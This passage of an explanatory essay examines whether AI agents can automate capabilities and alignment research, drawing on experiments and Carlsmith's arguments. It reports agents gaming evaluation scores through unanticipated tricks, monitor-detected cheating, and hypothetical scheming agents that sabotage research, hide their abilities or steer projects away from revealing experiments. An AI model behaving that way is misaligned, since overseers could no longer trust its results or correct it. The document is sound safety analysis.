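Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. From this, the team infers that each doubling of efficiency needs twice the research effort of the one before to take the same time. For progress to accelerate, a 4.5-point gain in capability must therefore more than double research effort, which means raising it by over

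ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.154,

or about 15%, per point.

They estimate the actual figure from the 4-fold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff and a 16-point rise in the ECI since early 2025. This gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% per point, but they think the 4-fold gain is very likely too high. If the company-wide speed-up was below twofold, as Anthropic estimated, the figure is under 4.4% per point, less than a third of the threshold.

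The return from automating implementation may be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But agents that only implement can't benefit from the additional feedback from research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn describe, because an AI system's taste improves research only when that system directs the experiments.

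Even a real acceleration might not last if AI improves only some parts of model development. Cunningham's team calls such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost and agents can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total cost 1.8-fold, and making it free reduces the total only 2-fold. The largest gains may come in work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, with smaller gains in designing new architectures. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. For example, GPU code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast.

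New algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved 2.5-fold per year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this pattern continues, agents could discover better methods faster than labs can afford the compute to use them. Revenue from better models can pay for more compute, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower than the feedback loop through algorithms.

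They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities alone can sustain a feedback loop. Agents that are good at raising scores could speed up coding, mathematics and algorithm design while making slow progress on messier work, including work that requires research taste. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Narrow progress could still lead to broader gains, for instance if an agent trying to improve a benchmark score discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

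## What the gap means for handing alignment research to AI

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Some researchers want to hand much of it to AI systems, because more powerful systems may arrive before people have worked out how to make them safe. Agents that carry out specified tasks well but choose research directions badly would suit some parts of this plan much better than others.

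### From Leike's proposal to current plans

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people could build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to help align its successors, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He thought this could work partly because judging an idea is often easier than having one, so people could pick the best of many machine-written proposals. The Stanford execution study gives some reason to doubt this, since experts' scores for proposals poorly predicted how the projects turned out.

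In July 2023, OpenAI set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of compute. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the team. According to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent systems.

OpenAI's current goal is broader. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Some people hope that recursive self-improvement will also produce a breakthrough in alignment, but Fortune reports that many safety experts fear such self-improvement.

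*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises a typical version of the plan. Developers first confirm that their agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing their own objective. The agents then do empirical alignment research and help gather evidence on whether the next generation is scheming. If the evidence suggests it isn't, that generation joins the work, and people hand over a larger share of the research each time.

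### The worry and the replies to it

The execution–judgment gap could make this plan speed up the wrong research. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents do best where success can be measured.
2. Some central alignment questions have no agreed measure.
3. People can supply directions only as fast as they can review results.

If all three are true, automation may speed up capabilities research and measurable safety work more than the rest of alignment research.

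Most of the evidence so far supports the premise about measurement, although missing feedback may explain part of what looks like weak judgment. One reply is that companies have commercial reasons to fix the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that product design, business strategy and cancer research also need good work that can't be scored quickly. But he warns that companies may automate AI research well before these other fields, which would leave little time to apply any solution to alignment.

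According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment lacks good measures mainly because developers can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it could. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues also list steering a body of research among the important tasks that people are bad at checking. If they are right, people may have trouble telling whether agents have become better at choosing research directions.

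Researchers already have benchmarks for many alignment failures, and other questions can become testable as models improve. Carlsmith gives the example of deceptive alignment, which was once mostly theoretical but which researchers can now study with experiments. This leaves less of the field unmeasured, but the remaining questions could still be the most important.

Carlsmith suggests that people could let automated research continue while they review it, and step in only when they find a problem. But these problems are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to rush when agents produce a lot of work. They also argue that training agents on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

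Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers provides evidence that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become about 59,000 to 1 (3¹⁰). If all ten rely on the same untested assumption and together amount to only one piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance of scheming. Agents with the same training may share assumptions that nobody has noticed, so more papers could make developers more confident without providing much more evidence.

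None of this shows how far capabilities research would get ahead of alignment research. Carlsmith notes that bad evaluation slows capabilities research too, and that alignment experiments often need less compute. But a developer can repeat a failed training run, whereas a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) was an early test of automated alignment research. Agents worked on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The researchers chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled which of two chat replies was better, and the agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters from those imperfect labels.

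Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, with no limit on how often they could submit predictions for scoring. They recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for the human researchers, who had tuned four existing methods.

People chose the problem and the metric, and gave each agent a different, loosely described research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Results were also much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. A little human guidance on where to look therefore helped, even though the agents already had a score to improve. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that the real question is when machines will be able to propose such directions effectively.

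The methods transferred unevenly. The best one also worked on checking maths and code after the team retuned its settings, while another worked on maths but not code. The team tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by only half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they used a poor way of extracting the model's own preferences, so this isn't clear evidence that the method fails at scale. They also warn that agents tend to find tricks that suit one dataset or model.

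Some of the tricks avoided the research problem. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. They also changed one prediction at a time and used the change in the score to work out the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the team patched the environment.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. They also question whether agents need research taste, since trying many different ideas may work just as well if only the results matter. That is plausible when a run takes less than two hours and returns a reliable score, but trying many ideas is much less helpful for deciding what the score should measure.

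### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on a wider set of problems. The researchers picked ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and found public benchmarks for each. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the failure out of a small open-weight model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

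A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

They also paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures.

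| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | None | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | None | – |
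| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the failure in open-ended conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. These results are much better evidence of generalisation than high scores on the original benchmarks alone. The agents reduced the failures but were far from eliminating most of them.

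Chen and colleagues don't treat the human results as directly comparable to the agents', because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

The scoring made a single attempt especially risky. The score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. A person who saw that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

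The experiment also tested whether the agents needed human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiment, where assigned directions helped a lot. The agents ran a newer model, which may be better at choosing an approach. They also started from a survey of existing methods, which may have given them most of the direction they needed. For example, 98% of their sycophancy methods followed one published approach. Human guidance may therefore help less when the literature already points to a good method.

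People still chose which failures to fix and how to measure them. When agents improved their score on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so a person who picked a single convenient test would have got a good score but a model that was hardly safer.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But this time Petri supplied the score the agent was trying to raise, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. The score also covers only the ten chosen failures, while production training must address many others.

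A monitor found cheating in 39 of the main experiment's 1,601 attempts, but none of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also expect some dangerous failures to be too new or rare to have benchmarks, which would leave agents with no score to improve. Other failures may appear only over days of work, so alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities.

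### Carlsmith's case for automating the checkable part first

Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research by how people can check the results. They can test empirical claims with further experiments, but they have to judge conceptual claims by thinking and arguing about them, because neither experiments nor mathematics can settle them in time. The distinction doesn't depend on the kind of thinking that produced the idea. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because others could test it.

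One empirical finding he cites is that training a model to write insecure code also made it misaligned in other ways. His examples of conceptual work include defining agency precisely, identifying threats that nobody can test yet, and planning how to make superintelligence safe. Deciding which experiments to prioritize can require conceptual research, so the distinction between empirical and conceptual work partly overlaps with the one between execution and judgment.

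He argues that developers could automate empirical work first, because people have a good record of judging it in other sciences and experiments on AI models are fast. Developers could then use the automated work to improve the methods for checking the rest of alignment research.

For example, researchers could take recent string theory results that a model hasn't seen and have physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the model's help. If some form of structured debate between AI systems reliably led these physicists to the right answers, that would be a reason to trust such debate more on conceptual questions.

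The step from checkable to uncheckable work is the weakest part of this argument. Bowkis and colleagues note that an agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests might learn about honesty, or only about the tests. Carlsmith proposes studying how well skills carry over from easy problems to harder ones that people can still check. This would provide useful evidence, but applying it to problems nobody can check would still be an extrapolation.

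Flaws that an agent misses are particularly hard to catch. A person can usually confirm a flaw that the agent finds in a safety plan, but confirming that the plan has no flaws may require as much insight as writing it did.

The argument could also be circular if building a trustworthy automated researcher requires major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, just as building a system that can do physics doesn't require doing much physics. But he accepts that he could be wrong, and that the case for trusting such a system is partly conceptual.

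Carlsmith's case against automation also includes scheming and a lack of resources. Scheming agents could sabotage research or hide how well they can do it. He replies that the first sufficiently capable systems may not scheme, and that developers may be able to detect or prevent scheming. As a last resort, people could check the work so strictly that even a schemer's output would be usable, but he considers this very dangerous and better suited to empirical work.

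He has no clever solution to the shortage of time, data and staff, and he thinks slowing capabilities research would remain extremely important even if automation worked. He thinks safe automation has "a real shot" and that the alternatives, such as a long global pause, are no safer to rely on.

### If the gap lasts

If agents remain better at carrying out specified tasks than at choosing research directions, people could stay in charge of the research agenda, because agents would still need them to decide what to study. This would also limit how fast capabilities research can go. Alignment researchers would gain time by giving agents well-specified problems. Wen and colleagues say the field has more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgment.

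The same gap could instead produce a lot of competent work on the wrong questions. Agents would fix the failures that have benchmarks, and the accumulating good results could make a model look safe even though nobody had studied the most dangerous problem. People would still officially set the agenda, but they might keep choosing projects that agents can finish.

Which of these happens could depend on how long review takes. Suppose a team has 100 working hours a week and spends 60 on measurable problems and 40 on the rest. Agents take over the measurable work and produce ten times as much of it. If reviewing their results takes 30 hours, the team has 70 hours for the other problems, 75% more than before. If reviewing the same agents' results takes 80 hours, the team has only 20 hours for the other problems, half as many as before.

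A lab can influence this by limiting how much agent work it accepts and reserving time for questions without a score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents to condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check properly. Commercial pressure works against limits on agent work because measurable results are easier to show to managers and customers. Treating the hopeful outcome as the default would therefore be misleading.

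### If judgment catches up

Better judgment would remove much of the original worry, because agents could also make progress on questions without a score. People might then act like a funding body, comparing proposals and allocating resources without directing the projects, which is how Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage of automation. But the same judgment would speed up capabilities research, so alignment research wouldn't necessarily advance relative to it.

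The agents' aims would also matter more. Skill at choosing research directions isn't evidence of good aims. An honest agent looking for a hidden flaw in a model has to know which experiment would reveal it. An agent that wanted to keep the flaw hidden would need the same knowledge to steer the project away from that experiment. Both would score highly on a test of research taste, especially if the dishonest one behaved well during tests.

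Carlsmith expects that AI systems able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best people, partly because they would eventually need to solve alignment for themselves. If so, the same system could easily have both great skill and dangerous aims.

Evidence about an agent's aims has to come from elsewhere, such as its behavior in many situations or studies of its internal workings. A developer could also ask people and differently trained models which experiments would be most likely to expose a problem, then check whether the agent keeps leaving those experiments out of its agenda. Repeated omissions would be a good reason to stop and investigate. Finding none would be much weaker evidence of good aims, because the agent might be avoiding an experiment that nobody else had thought of.
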